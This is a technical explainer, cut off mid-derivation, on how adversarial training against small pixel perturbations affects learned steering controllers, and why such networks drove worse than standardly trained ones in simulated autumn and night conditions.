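# Adversarial training and distribution shift in robot controllers: failures in autumn and at night

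## Learned controllers, adversarial training and distribution shift

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to withstand tiny changes to its input chosen to do the most harm. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) applied it to networks that steer a car from camera images. The networks learned on summer and winter roads, and none of the adversarially trained ones could handle simulated drives in autumn and at night.

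In machine learning, "robust" often has a much narrower, mathematical meaning than in ordinary speech, where a robust driver is one who can handle fog, dusk and wet leaves. The narrower meaning makes the result less strange.

### How a network learns to steer

A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings, such as camera images, into steering or motor commands without hand-written rules about things like lane markings or kerbs. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how this works in a real car. People drove with three cameras behind the windscreen while a computer logged the video and the steering. The team at the chipmaker NVIDIA recorded the steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, a straight road gives 0, and left and right turns have opposite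 signs. By late March 2016, the team had collected about 72 hours of driving data.

For each image, the network outputs a value of 1/r. The training program squares the difference between that value and the human driver's, then adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 weights to reduce the average squared difference. Minimising a network's average error on the training data is called standard training, or empirical risk minimisation. The networks in the autumn and night study learned from a human driver in much the same way, and output the curvature of the road ahead.

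Recordings of good driving don't show how to recover from mistakes, and Bojarski and colleagues warn that a network trained on them alone will let the car drift slowly off the road. They therefore added views from the two side cameras, plus digitally shifted or rotated images, and paired each with a steering value that would bring the car back within two seconds. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) had already explained the underlying problem. One mistake can lead a learner to observations that the expert never encountered, where further mistakes are more likely, and the errors compound.

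An open-loop test does not show how a controller's errors affect the images it receives next. The tester feeds recorded images to the network and compares each output with the human's steering, but the output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated car, so the next image depends on where the car has gone. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), an open-loop test scores a controller on the situations an expert got into, while a closed-loop test scores it on the situations it brings about itself. Bojarski and colleagues built a closed-loop simulator from recorded video. Software altered each frame to match the position where the network's steering would have put the car. When the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the program counted a human intervention and reset the car.

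The two kinds of test can disagree badly. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores for seven driving systems and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between the distance error of the planned path and the closed-loop driving score. Less error went with better driving, as expected, but with only seven systems the correlation is indistinguishable from chance. The system with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score. Newer open-loop scores, which count collisions, departures from the road and progress along the route, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Open-loop scores can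 therefore be useful, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery, which is a serious gap when the question is about crashes.

The autumn and night result comes from a closed-loop test in a simulator. Most such testing is done in simulators for safety, a limit that *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) also notes. However, Bojarski and colleagues tested their network on New Jersey roads, where it steered for about 98% of a typical drive.

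### Small changes that do the most harm

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 160 by 48 pixels, the size in the 2022 driving study, contains 160 × 48 × 3 = 23,040 of them, each between 0 and 255. An adversarial perturbation, written μ here, is a small change to that list, chosen to make the network err. "Small" needs a measure, and researchers mostly use one of two norms:

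$$\lVert \mu \rVert_\infty = \max_j |\mu_j| \qquad\qquad \lVert \mu \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \mu_j^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a big change to a few pixels can have the same ℓ2 norm as a faint change to all of them. The attack budget ε is the largest norm that the attacker may use. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets the attacker raise or lower each of the 23,040 numbers by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. People usually miss such a change or take it for noise. Lechner and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm and trained with budgets from 0 to 8.

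Finding a harmful perturbation turns out to be cheap. Let $f_\theta$ be a network with weights θ, x an image, y the right output, and L the loss, which for steering could be the squared error. The gradient of L with respect to x shows, pixel by pixel, whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises it:

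$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such faint changes can matter because their effects add up. If some part of the network sums n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attack that changes each input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even if each change stays the same size. With 23,040 inputs, a one-step change to each moves the sum as far as a 23,040-step change to one input of average weight, which is about ninety times an input's full range. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its effects mostly cancel out.

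Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single jump into a series of small steps, with a fresh gradient at each one. This is the iterated method, I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x_k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_k), y)\big) \Big\}$$

Here α is the step size. The clipping function moves any value more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value.

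Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and the gradient of the loss there is −0.3. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, and a negative sign means that darkening the pixel increases the loss, so with ε = 8 it sets the pixel to 120 − 8 = 112. I-FGSM with α = 1 lowers the pixel only to 119, then recomputes the gradient, now that every other pixel has changed too. If the sign stays negative, the pixel reaches 112 after eight steps and clipping keeps it there. If the sign has flipped, the pixel goes back up to 120. Because I-FGSM can correct earlier steps, it usually finds more damaging perturbations than FGSM does when ε is small.

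### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. The two objectives differ by one term:

$$\underbrace{\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)}_{\text{standard training}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert \mu \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\mu), y_i\big)}_{\text{adversarial training}}$$

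The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches around each training image for the permitted change that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those altered images. The correct answer $y_i$ stays the same, assuming that no permitted change is large enough to alter how one should steer. An exact search is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so in practice FGSM or I-FGSM approximates it, and the program repeats the attack as the weights change.

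In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) focused on this min-max problem and explained that a solution with a small adversarial loss would guarantee that no permitted perturbation fools the network. The guarantee covers only permitted perturbations, and it depends on the search finding the worst of them, or one nearly as bad. To test the search, they restarted a close relative of I-FGSM from 100,000 random points for each of five example images, and the attacks ended at very similar loss values. This makes a much worse perturbation nearby unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

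Adversarial training works for its intended purpose. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it misread 89.4% of them when the images were altered with FGSM. After adversarial training, it misread 17.9%. They also noted that their method differs from ordinary data augmentation, which adds inputs expected in use, such as shifted images. Adversarial inputs are unlikely to occur naturally and are added to expose flaws in the network.

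This protection usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, an effect known as the robustness-accuracy trade-off. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured it for published image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, networks adversarially trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than standard networks of the same or a closely related design. For the 41 networks with an exact match, the gap was 7.9 points. The most robust of the adversarially trained networks classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% under attack.

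Better training methods may shrink this gap, but in some problems no method can remove it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple artificial task with two classes. One input agrees with the right answer 95% of the time, and a small perturbation cannot reverse it. Many other inputs are each very weakly correlated with the answer. Together they give more than 99% accuracy, but a small perturbation can reverse all of these correlations. Any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore has at most 19% under attack, while one that uses only the first input gets 95% in both cases. More data does not help, because the trade-off is inherent in the task. Tsipras and colleagues also found that with few training examples, adversarial training sometimes raised ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits.

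Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* that a robot acts continuously, so a single accuracy figure may not reflect how it performs. The same total error may be harmless when spread across every frame but can send a car off the road when concentrated in one bend.

### When the world changes instead

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment data that arises in the world, such as a change in season, weather or light. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) classifies a shift as natural if the images are unmodified, as with photographs from a new source. It classifies computer-generated fog, added noise and adversarial perturbations as synthetic because they modify the images.

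Shifts also differ, independently of that distinction, in what changes between training and use. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the rule connecting inputs to right answers, P(Y|X), stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates both with a network that controls traffic lights from the number of vehicles in each lane. Heavier traffic brings unfamiliar counts, which is a covariate shift. If the same counts now lead to a different build-up over the next few minutes, that is a concept shift.

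For a car, which of these kinds of shift autumn causes depends on what we treat as the input. If X is the whole scene, nightfall changes how the input looks but not the correct response to it, since a given bend needs the same steering at noon and at midnight. If X is a single cue within the scene, the correct response to it can change. Suppose that on every training road a clean strip of grass or snow marks the edge of the asphalt. The strip predicts the right steering in summer and winter, but in autumn leaves may cover both verge and road, and the most visible boundary may be the edge of a leaf pile. A network that relies on the strip then has a cue that no longer predicts the right steering, although the road has not moved. Such a cue is a spurious feature, whereas a core feature, like the course of the road, determines the right answer in every condition.

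*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when deployment brings kinds of input that training never contained, as autumn and night do here. If no training image shows a road at night, the training data do not determine P(Y|X) for night images. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing inputs from the two conditions, mostly near neighbours, and comparing the answers within each pair. Someone with labelled data from both conditions can then measure the shift, but a network trained only on summer and winter still lacks the correct answers for conditions it has not seen.

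### Other things called adversarial

Two other methods for robots and cars are also called adversarial training, and one of them, domain-adversarial adaptation, is designed for changes in weather and light. It trains an image-recognition network against a second network. In *Addressing Appearance Change in Outdoor Robotics with Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner (2017) trained the second network to identify which condition an image came from, using the recognition network's internal features. At the same time, they trained the recognition network to produce features that made the condition hard to identify. The method doesn't perturb any pixels, but it does need unlabelled images from the new condition, so that condition is not really unseen. On a test of recognising 20 places along a route, it raised accuracy from 68% to 82% when the labelled images were overcast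 and the test images sunny. From day to night, accuracy was only 27% to 30%, compared with 90% for a network trained on labelled night images.

Adversarial training can also mean training against other road users. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a scheme in which an opponent controls the other road users and looks for plausible behaviour, such as an aggressive cut-in, that makes the driving system do badly. The driving system then trains against that behaviour, and the two take turns. This is also a min-max problem, but the opponent chooses manoeuvres instead of pixel values, and it cannot change the season or the light. The networks that failed in autumn and at night had trained against pixel perturbations.

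## Why robustness to small pixel changes does not extend to autumn or night

Adversarial training with a budget of 8 prepares a network for images in which no pixel value has changed by more than eight steps. Nightfall changes pixel values much more. If the value of an asphalt pixel drops from 120 by day to 30 at night, it has changed by 90 steps, more than 11 times the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this one change puts the night image outside the region that the training covered, even if the other 23,039 values stay the same.

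*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) describes robustness to small pixel changes as local. It compares a traffic sign in sunshine with the same sign in a snowstorm. The sign's meaning is the same, but the two pictures have very different pixel values. A rotation follows a formula with one parameter, the angle, but no formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats small perturbations and distribution shifts as separate problems with separate algorithms.

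A network may still drive well at night without a guarantee. Standard training guarantees nothing about altered images, yet it gave the best driving across all four conditions. Even an ordinary summer drive takes a network outside the guaranteed region. When the car moves forward a metre, the edge of the road crosses some pixels, and their values can change by far more than eight steps. Networks often cope with such images anyway, and only experiments can show how far this ability extends. The size of the pixel changes therefore explains why adversarial training offers no guarantee at night, but not why adversarially trained networks drove worse than standard ones.

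A bigger budget wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the asphalt has the value 120 and the grass beside it 160. With a budget of 20, an attacker can bring both to 140, and the edge of the road disappears. With a budget of 90, the attacker can redraw the edge somewhere else. Adversarial training would still treat the original steering as correct, although no driver could work it out from such a picture. A budget of 90 may be large enough to turn a daytime photograph into its night version, but it also allows pictures of other roads.

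### What normalisation cancels

The falling pixel overstates the difficulty in one respect. Lechner and colleagues normalised each image before passing it to the network, so that its values had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Suppose that dusk changes every value x to ax + b, where a (greater than zero) sets the contrast and b shifts the brightness. If the original image has mean m and standard deviation s, the new one has mean am + b and standard deviation as. Normalising it gives

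$$\frac{(ax+b)-(am+b)}{as} = \frac{x-m}{s}$$

Both a and b cancel when the image is normalised. In a daytime image with mean m = 100 and standard deviation s = 40, a pixel of 120 has the normalised value (120 − 100)/40 = 0.5. If night divides every value by four, the pixel falls to 30, the mean to 25 and the standard deviation to 10, so the normalised value is still (30 − 25)/10 = 0.5. The network therefore receives the same input as by day.

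Real nights don't darken a scene uniformly. Two patches of asphalt that both have the value 120 by day may have values of 120 inside the headlight beam and 10 outside it at night, and no choice of a and b can map one value to two. Lamps and oncoming headlights saturate the sensor at 255. They also raise the mean and standard deviation of the whole image, which shifts the normalised value of everything else. In the dark parts, rounding removes texture. After division by four, values of 120 and 121 both become 30, and normalisation can't separate them again.

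Normalisation also amplifies noise. If the sensor adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 steps, its standard deviation on the normalised scale is 2/40 = 0.05 by day and 2/10 = 0.2 at night, four times as large.

Normalisation can cancel less of the change in autumn, because the main change is in the foliage. Leaves turn yellow or brown, trees thin out and the ground changes colour and texture. Lechner and colleagues found that adversarial training did particular harm in autumn, so darkness can't be the whole explanation.

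### A budget for whole distributions

A controller's record over a season depends on the whole distribution of images it receives, and a guarantee can cover distributions as well as single images. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measured the gap between two distributions by their Wasserstein distance. Imagine pairing the images of one distribution with those of the other, and paying a cost c for turning each image into its partner. The distance is the average cost of the cheapest pairing:

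$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z') \sim M}\big[c(Z,Z')\big]$$

Here Π(P, Q) contains every possible pairing, and c is typically a squared norm. Robust training then minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P\big[L(f_\theta(X),Y)\big]$$

These distributions can contain images that are not in the training data, such as night images, which reweighting summer and winter images cannot produce. This is an advantage over measures such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which suit cases where the same images appear with different frequencies.

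Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that adversarial training is a special case of distributionally robust training. They use a distance, $W_p$, that raises each image's movement to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. Larger values of p give long moves more weight. When p = ∞, no image may move more than the allowed distance, and the scheme becomes ordinary adversarial training.

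Suppose there are 1,000 training images, the budget is 8, and turning an image into its night version takes 90 steps. With p = 1, only the average movement counts, so the attacker can convert at most 88 images. With p = 2 the limit is seven, and with p = ∞ it is zero. Converting all 1,000 takes an average movement of 90 whatever the value of p, so no choice of p covers a drive that takes place entirely at night.

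Sinha and colleagues promise only "small to moderate" robustness. They replace the fixed limit ρ with a penalty γ for each unit of transport cost. If the loss is smooth and γ is large, the function to maximise has a single peak, so the worst image is easy to find. Lowering γ allows larger changes to the image, but eventually the function no longer has a single peak, and the search is no longer guaranteed to find the worst image.

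They do provide an upper limit on the worst average loss for any ρ, equal to γρ plus the average penalised loss. With a squared cost, extending the reach from 8 steps to 90 makes ρ about 127 times larger. If γ stays fixed, γρ grows in proportion, and the limit is probably too high to be informative. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) extends a related guarantee to image corruptions and new domains, but it also requires the test distribution to stay within a set distance of the original.

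### Error in a new domain

Another line of theory drops the budget and asks what limits a classifier's error in a new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers with two possible outputs, such as "left" and "right". Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, it reads

$$\operatorname{err}_T(h) \;\le\; \operatorname{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

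S is the source domain, here summer and winter, and T is the target domain, here autumn or night. The classifier h comes from a class 𝓗, for example all the classifiers that a given network design can compute. λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in 𝓗 achieves across the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in 𝓗 does well in both.

The middle term, the divergence d, is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in 𝓗, between how often a pair disagrees in the source domain and how often it disagrees in the target domain. Two networks may agree on nearly every summer and winter image but disagree on most night images, and no one can tell from the training data which of them is right at night.

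Adversarial training directly affects the first term, usually raising it because accuracy on unaltered images tends to fall. It leaves the other two uncontrolled because it uses no images from autumn or night. Domain-adversarial adaptation is designed to reduce the divergence. Its second network, which is trained to identify the condition an image came from, resembles a test that Ben-David and colleagues proposed. Their test trains a classifier to distinguish unlabelled source images from unlabelled target images, and fewer errors indicate a larger divergence.

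Day and night images are easy to tell apart. If classifiers in the relevant class can separate them perfectly, d reaches its maximum of 2 and the middle term equals 1. The bound then allows any error rate up to 100%, so it can't be used to predict whether the controller will fail at night.

### How errors compound on the road

Ben-David and colleagues' bound applies to images drawn from a fixed distribution, whereas a car's steering affects which images come next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can matter. Let J be the expected total cost of a drive of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let η be the average rate at which the learned controller π departs from the choices of the expert π\* in situations that the expert encounters. Then

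$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\eta$$

With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the expected extra loss is about 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 if each mistake affects only its own step, but it can reach 200² × 0.001 = 40 if mistakes compound.

The figure of 40 assumes the worst possible timing. An average mistake rate of 0.001 per step over 200 steps could mean a 20% chance of a mistake on the first step and no chance of one later. If that first mistake takes the car off the road for good, all 200 steps count as failures, so the expected number of failed steps is 0.2 × 200 = 40. If the risk is the same at every step and the car still can't recover, the expected number is about 19.

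*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* gives a second bound for cases where the expert could take over after any single mistake and limit the extra cost to u. The total extra cost is then at most uTη, or 1 in the example if u = 5. The rate η is now measured in situations that the controller itself brings about, so the controller must also perform well after its own mistakes. The paper's remedy is to let the controller drive, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, and retrain on the enlarged data.

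A new season changes η, the error rate in these formulas. If night raises it from 0.001 to 0.005, the extra cost without compounding rises from 0.2 to 1, and the worst case rises from 40 to 200, which is failure at every step. Adversarial training also raises η if it reduces accuracy, so a modest loss on recorded images could mean many more crashes. A controller that learned to return to its lane in summer and winter may also recover less well at night, because it has never practised in the dark.

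Later theoretical work has found both milder and more severe worst cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that growth with the square of T is avoidable. If the training loss penalises a controller for giving the expert's action a low probability, the controller's worst-case shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert is deterministic, the class of possible controllers includes the expert and the same controller operates at every step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, performance relative to the expert didn't get worse as the task got longer.

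But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that such guarantees require the controller to match the expert more closely than is possible when actions are continuous, as in steering. The paper constructs systems in which disturbances die away without correction, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, relative to the best achievable error on the expert's data. The demonstrations fit two different systems, and a controller that copies the expert well destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, random commands, or none at all, caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned controller.

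These are deliberately hard cases. The walking robot also has continuous actions, and it shows that such growth isn't inevitable. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds on their result with two remedies: executing several predicted actions in a row, and collecting more exploratory demonstrations. Neither remedy supplies images of a season missing from the demonstrations.

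### Where some transfer is plausible

There is still a reasonable case that adversarial training helps with some natural shifts. For a small budget, the worst loss near an image is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert\mu\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\mu),y\big) \approx L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1$$

where the last norm adds up the absolute sensitivity of the loss to every pixel. Adversarial training therefore works roughly like standard training with a penalty on sensitivity, and it tends to produce a smoother function, whose output changes less when the pixels change. The objective enforces this only within the budget. If the smoothness happens to extend further, larger changes will disturb the steering less too.

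Adversarial training is most likely to help with sensor noise. In the night image above, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the normalised scale, as large as an eight-step change to the daytime image (8/40). A network trained against deliberately harmful changes of that size may well tolerate random ones, but that would not help it with the night image's headlight cones or missing texture.

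Smoothness also has two opposing effects on Ben-David and colleagues' bound. If training in effect restricts the network to a smaller class of smooth functions, that class contains fewer pairs of classifiers that could disagree at night, so the divergence may shrink. But the smaller class may also lack a classifier that does well in both conditions, which would raise λ.

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) measured gains in practice. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) theoretically analysed linear classifiers with one core feature and one spurious feature. Perturbations often worsened performance under a shift, but ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature when it was only moderately correlated with the right answer. When the correlation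 was very strong, the benefit remained only if the core feature was easy to learn. A strip of grass or snow that marks the edge of every training road is very strongly correlated with the right answer, so by this analysis any benefit would depend on how easily the network can learn the course of the road itself.

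## How adversarial training can increase reliance on cues that change

Adversarial training also affects which cues a network uses. Many parts of a road image predict the right steering in summer and winter, but some are easier for an attack to corrupt. If the hardest cue to corrupt is a spurious one, adversarial training encourages the network to rely on it, and the network does worse when that cue changes. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows how this happens in linear models, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

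### What an attack adds to the error

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. In the version Moayeri and colleagues studied, the right answer y is a weighted sum of core features plus random noise. The inputs also include spurious features, which are correlated with the core features but carry no further information about y. With unlimited data, standard training gives every spurious feature a weight of zero, because any other weight would add error.

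The model has weights θ and outputs θ·x. Its error on an unaltered input x is y − θ·x, and a perturbation μ changes the error to y − θ·x − θ·μ. The attacker therefore wants θ·μ to have the largest possible magnitude and the sign that increases the error.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the small changes to the inputs add up as Goodfellow and colleagues described, and together they add ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, the most harmful move is along the direction of θ itself, and it adds ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker then does best to spend all of it on the input with the largest weight, which adds ε times that weight. One formula covers all these cases:

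$$\max_{\lVert\mu\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\big|\,y-\theta\cdot(x+\mu)\,\big| \;=\; \big|\,y-\theta\cdot x\,\big| + \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The norm with index q is called the dual of the attack norm. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The added term is the same for every x and y. Adversarial training squares the whole expression and averages it over the data, so large weights raise the loss even when the predictions are perfect. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, derive the same formula for a finite training set.

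### Two cues that agree in training

Suppose that y = x₁, and that a spurious input x₂ equals x₁ throughout training. Both have mean zero and variance one. Any two weights that sum to one predict y perfectly without an attack, so their errors under attack differ only through the dual norm of the weights. For ℓ2 attacks, this norm is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and √0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). With ε = 0.1, the squared error under attack is 0.01 for (1, 0) and 0.005 for (0.5, 0.5), so adversarial training splits the weight between the two inputs.

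If x₂ becomes independent of x₁ but keeps unit variance, the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) makes an error of 0.5(x₁ − x₂), so its mean squared error is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The model with weights (1, 0) still makes no error.

Moayeri and colleagues explain the preference as a game. An attacker can concentrate the entire ℓ2 budget on x₁ if the model uses only that input, but has to divide the budget if the model uses both. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every input by up to ε, so there is nothing to divide. The relevant norm for ℓ∞ attacks is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so neither has an advantage.

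The tie ends if the spurious input has a larger scale. If x₂ = 3x₁ in training, the weights (0, ⅓) also predict y perfectly, and their absolute values sum to only 0.33, so the best choice under ℓ∞ attacks ignores x₁. If x₂ then becomes independent of x₁ but keeps its variance of nine, the squared error is 2, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero.

| Spurious input in training | Weights | Norm under ℓ2 attacks | Norm under ℓ∞ attacks | Squared error once x₂ is independent |
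|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ = x₁ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ = 3x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ = 3x₁ | (0, ⅓) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |

When x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, standard training can give the same weights as adversarial training. Every perfect fit has the same average error, and ordinary gradient descent from zero also ends at (0.5, 0.5). The two methods differ when the copy is imperfect. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Standard training then gives weights of (1, 0), because any weight on x₂ adds noise to the output. Under ℓ2 attacks, the formula above implies that some weight moves to x₂ once ε exceeds about 0.04. At ε = 0.1, x₂ has about a third of the weight, and if it then becomes independent of x₁, the squared error rises from about 0.0003 to 0.23. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the noise breaks the tie in favour of x₁,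 so x₂ gets no weight.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated model with two core and three spurious features. Larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets shifted more weight to the spurious features, but larger ℓ∞ budgets did so only after the spurious features were scaled up. When they disrupted the spurious correlations, performance always dropped more for models trained on all the features than for models restricted to the core ones. In tests on image benchmarks, they also found that models relied more on backgrounds after adversarial training, more consistently for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞.

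Ribeiro and colleagues proved that beyond a certain budget, the dual norm dominates so much that the best weights are all zero. In the example with x₂ = x₁ and ℓ2 attacks, this happens when ε reaches about 1.8 if x₁ follows a normal distribution. A linear steering model with all its weights at zero would steer straight ahead whatever the camera showed.

### Which cues are large in a road image

Lechner and colleagues used ℓ∞ attacks in the driving study, so this theory predicts harm there only if the spurious cues are larger in scale than the core ones. All pixels share the range 0 to 255, and normalising an image divides them all by the same number, so any difference in scale must come from the contrast of the cues.

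Suppose a cue changes k pixels by A steps each when the correct steering changes by one unit. A linear controller that weights these pixels equally gives each a weight of 1/(kA), so the absolute weights sum to 1/A. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel by up to ε steps, so it can shift the steering by up to ε/A, regardless of the cue's area. With ε = 8, that is 0.2 units for a contrast (A) of 40 steps and 0.08 units for a contrast of 100. Under an ℓ2 attack, the maximum shift is proportional to 1/(A√k), so a larger area reduces it as well as a higher contrast.

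The colour of the grass or snow on the verge is one possible high-contrast cue. It may stand out against grey asphalt more than a worn lane marking or the texture of the road surface, and adversarial training would then favour it. This is a hypothesis, because crash counts don't show which cues a network used. One could test it by recolouring the verge in recorded summer images and checking whether this changes the steering of adversarially trained networks more than that of standard ones.

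Some evidence suggests that steering networks use roadside cues. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) found that the parts of an image that most influenced NVIDIA's steering network included lane markings and road edges, but also bushes lining the road. An early driving network built by Dean Pomerleau had trouble at a bridge. According to Scientific American, he worked out that it had been using grassy roadsides to find the direction of the road. Neither network had undergone adversarial training, so these cases show only that roadside vegetation is a plausible cue.

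Adversarial training should help if the spurious cues are fainter than the core ones. In a toy model in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training dropped exactly the features designed to be non-robust, even in settings where standard training kept every feature. It could likewise stop a network from steering partly by a faint tint in the winter images.

ℓ∞ training may also make a network depend on fewer inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with the Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights. Something similar happens in deep networks, according to *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in $\ell_{\infty}$-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023). It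 describes ℓ∞-trained image classifiers that concentrate on a few pixels and are more vulnerable than standard ones when random noise hits those pixels. A controller that depends on a small number of cues has less to fall back on when autumn changes one of them, even if the cue is a core feature such as a lane marking.

The linear theory has several gaps. Moayeri and colleagues assume that core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, but they note that a property such as colour can be entangled with the object itself. For example, the position of the verge's edge is informative in every season but its colour is not, and both come from the same pixels. The theory also describes an ideal model with unlimited data. In some of their image tests, ℓ∞ training made models rely less on spurious features than standard training did, a result they say their theory doesn't explain.

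### How easily each cue separates the answers

Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Their analysis of classifiers with two possible answers introduces two quantities. The first, separability (m), measures how cleanly a cue distinguishes the answers. A cue's values form a bell-shaped cluster for each answer, and m is the distance from the centre of either cluster to the midpoint between them, measured in units of the clusters' spread and then squared. A core cue used alone gives the right answer 84% of the time when m = 1 and 98% of the time when m = 4. The second quantity, ζ, is the share of training examples in which the spurious cue agrees with the right answer.

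Take one core and one spurious cue, each a single number with a spread of one. The core clusters have their centres at c₁ and −c₁, and the spurious ones at c₂ and −c₂. The solution that Wang and colleagues derive for ℓ∞ perturbations then reduces to weights in the proportion

$$(c_1-\varepsilon)\;:\;(\kappa c_2-\varepsilon)$$

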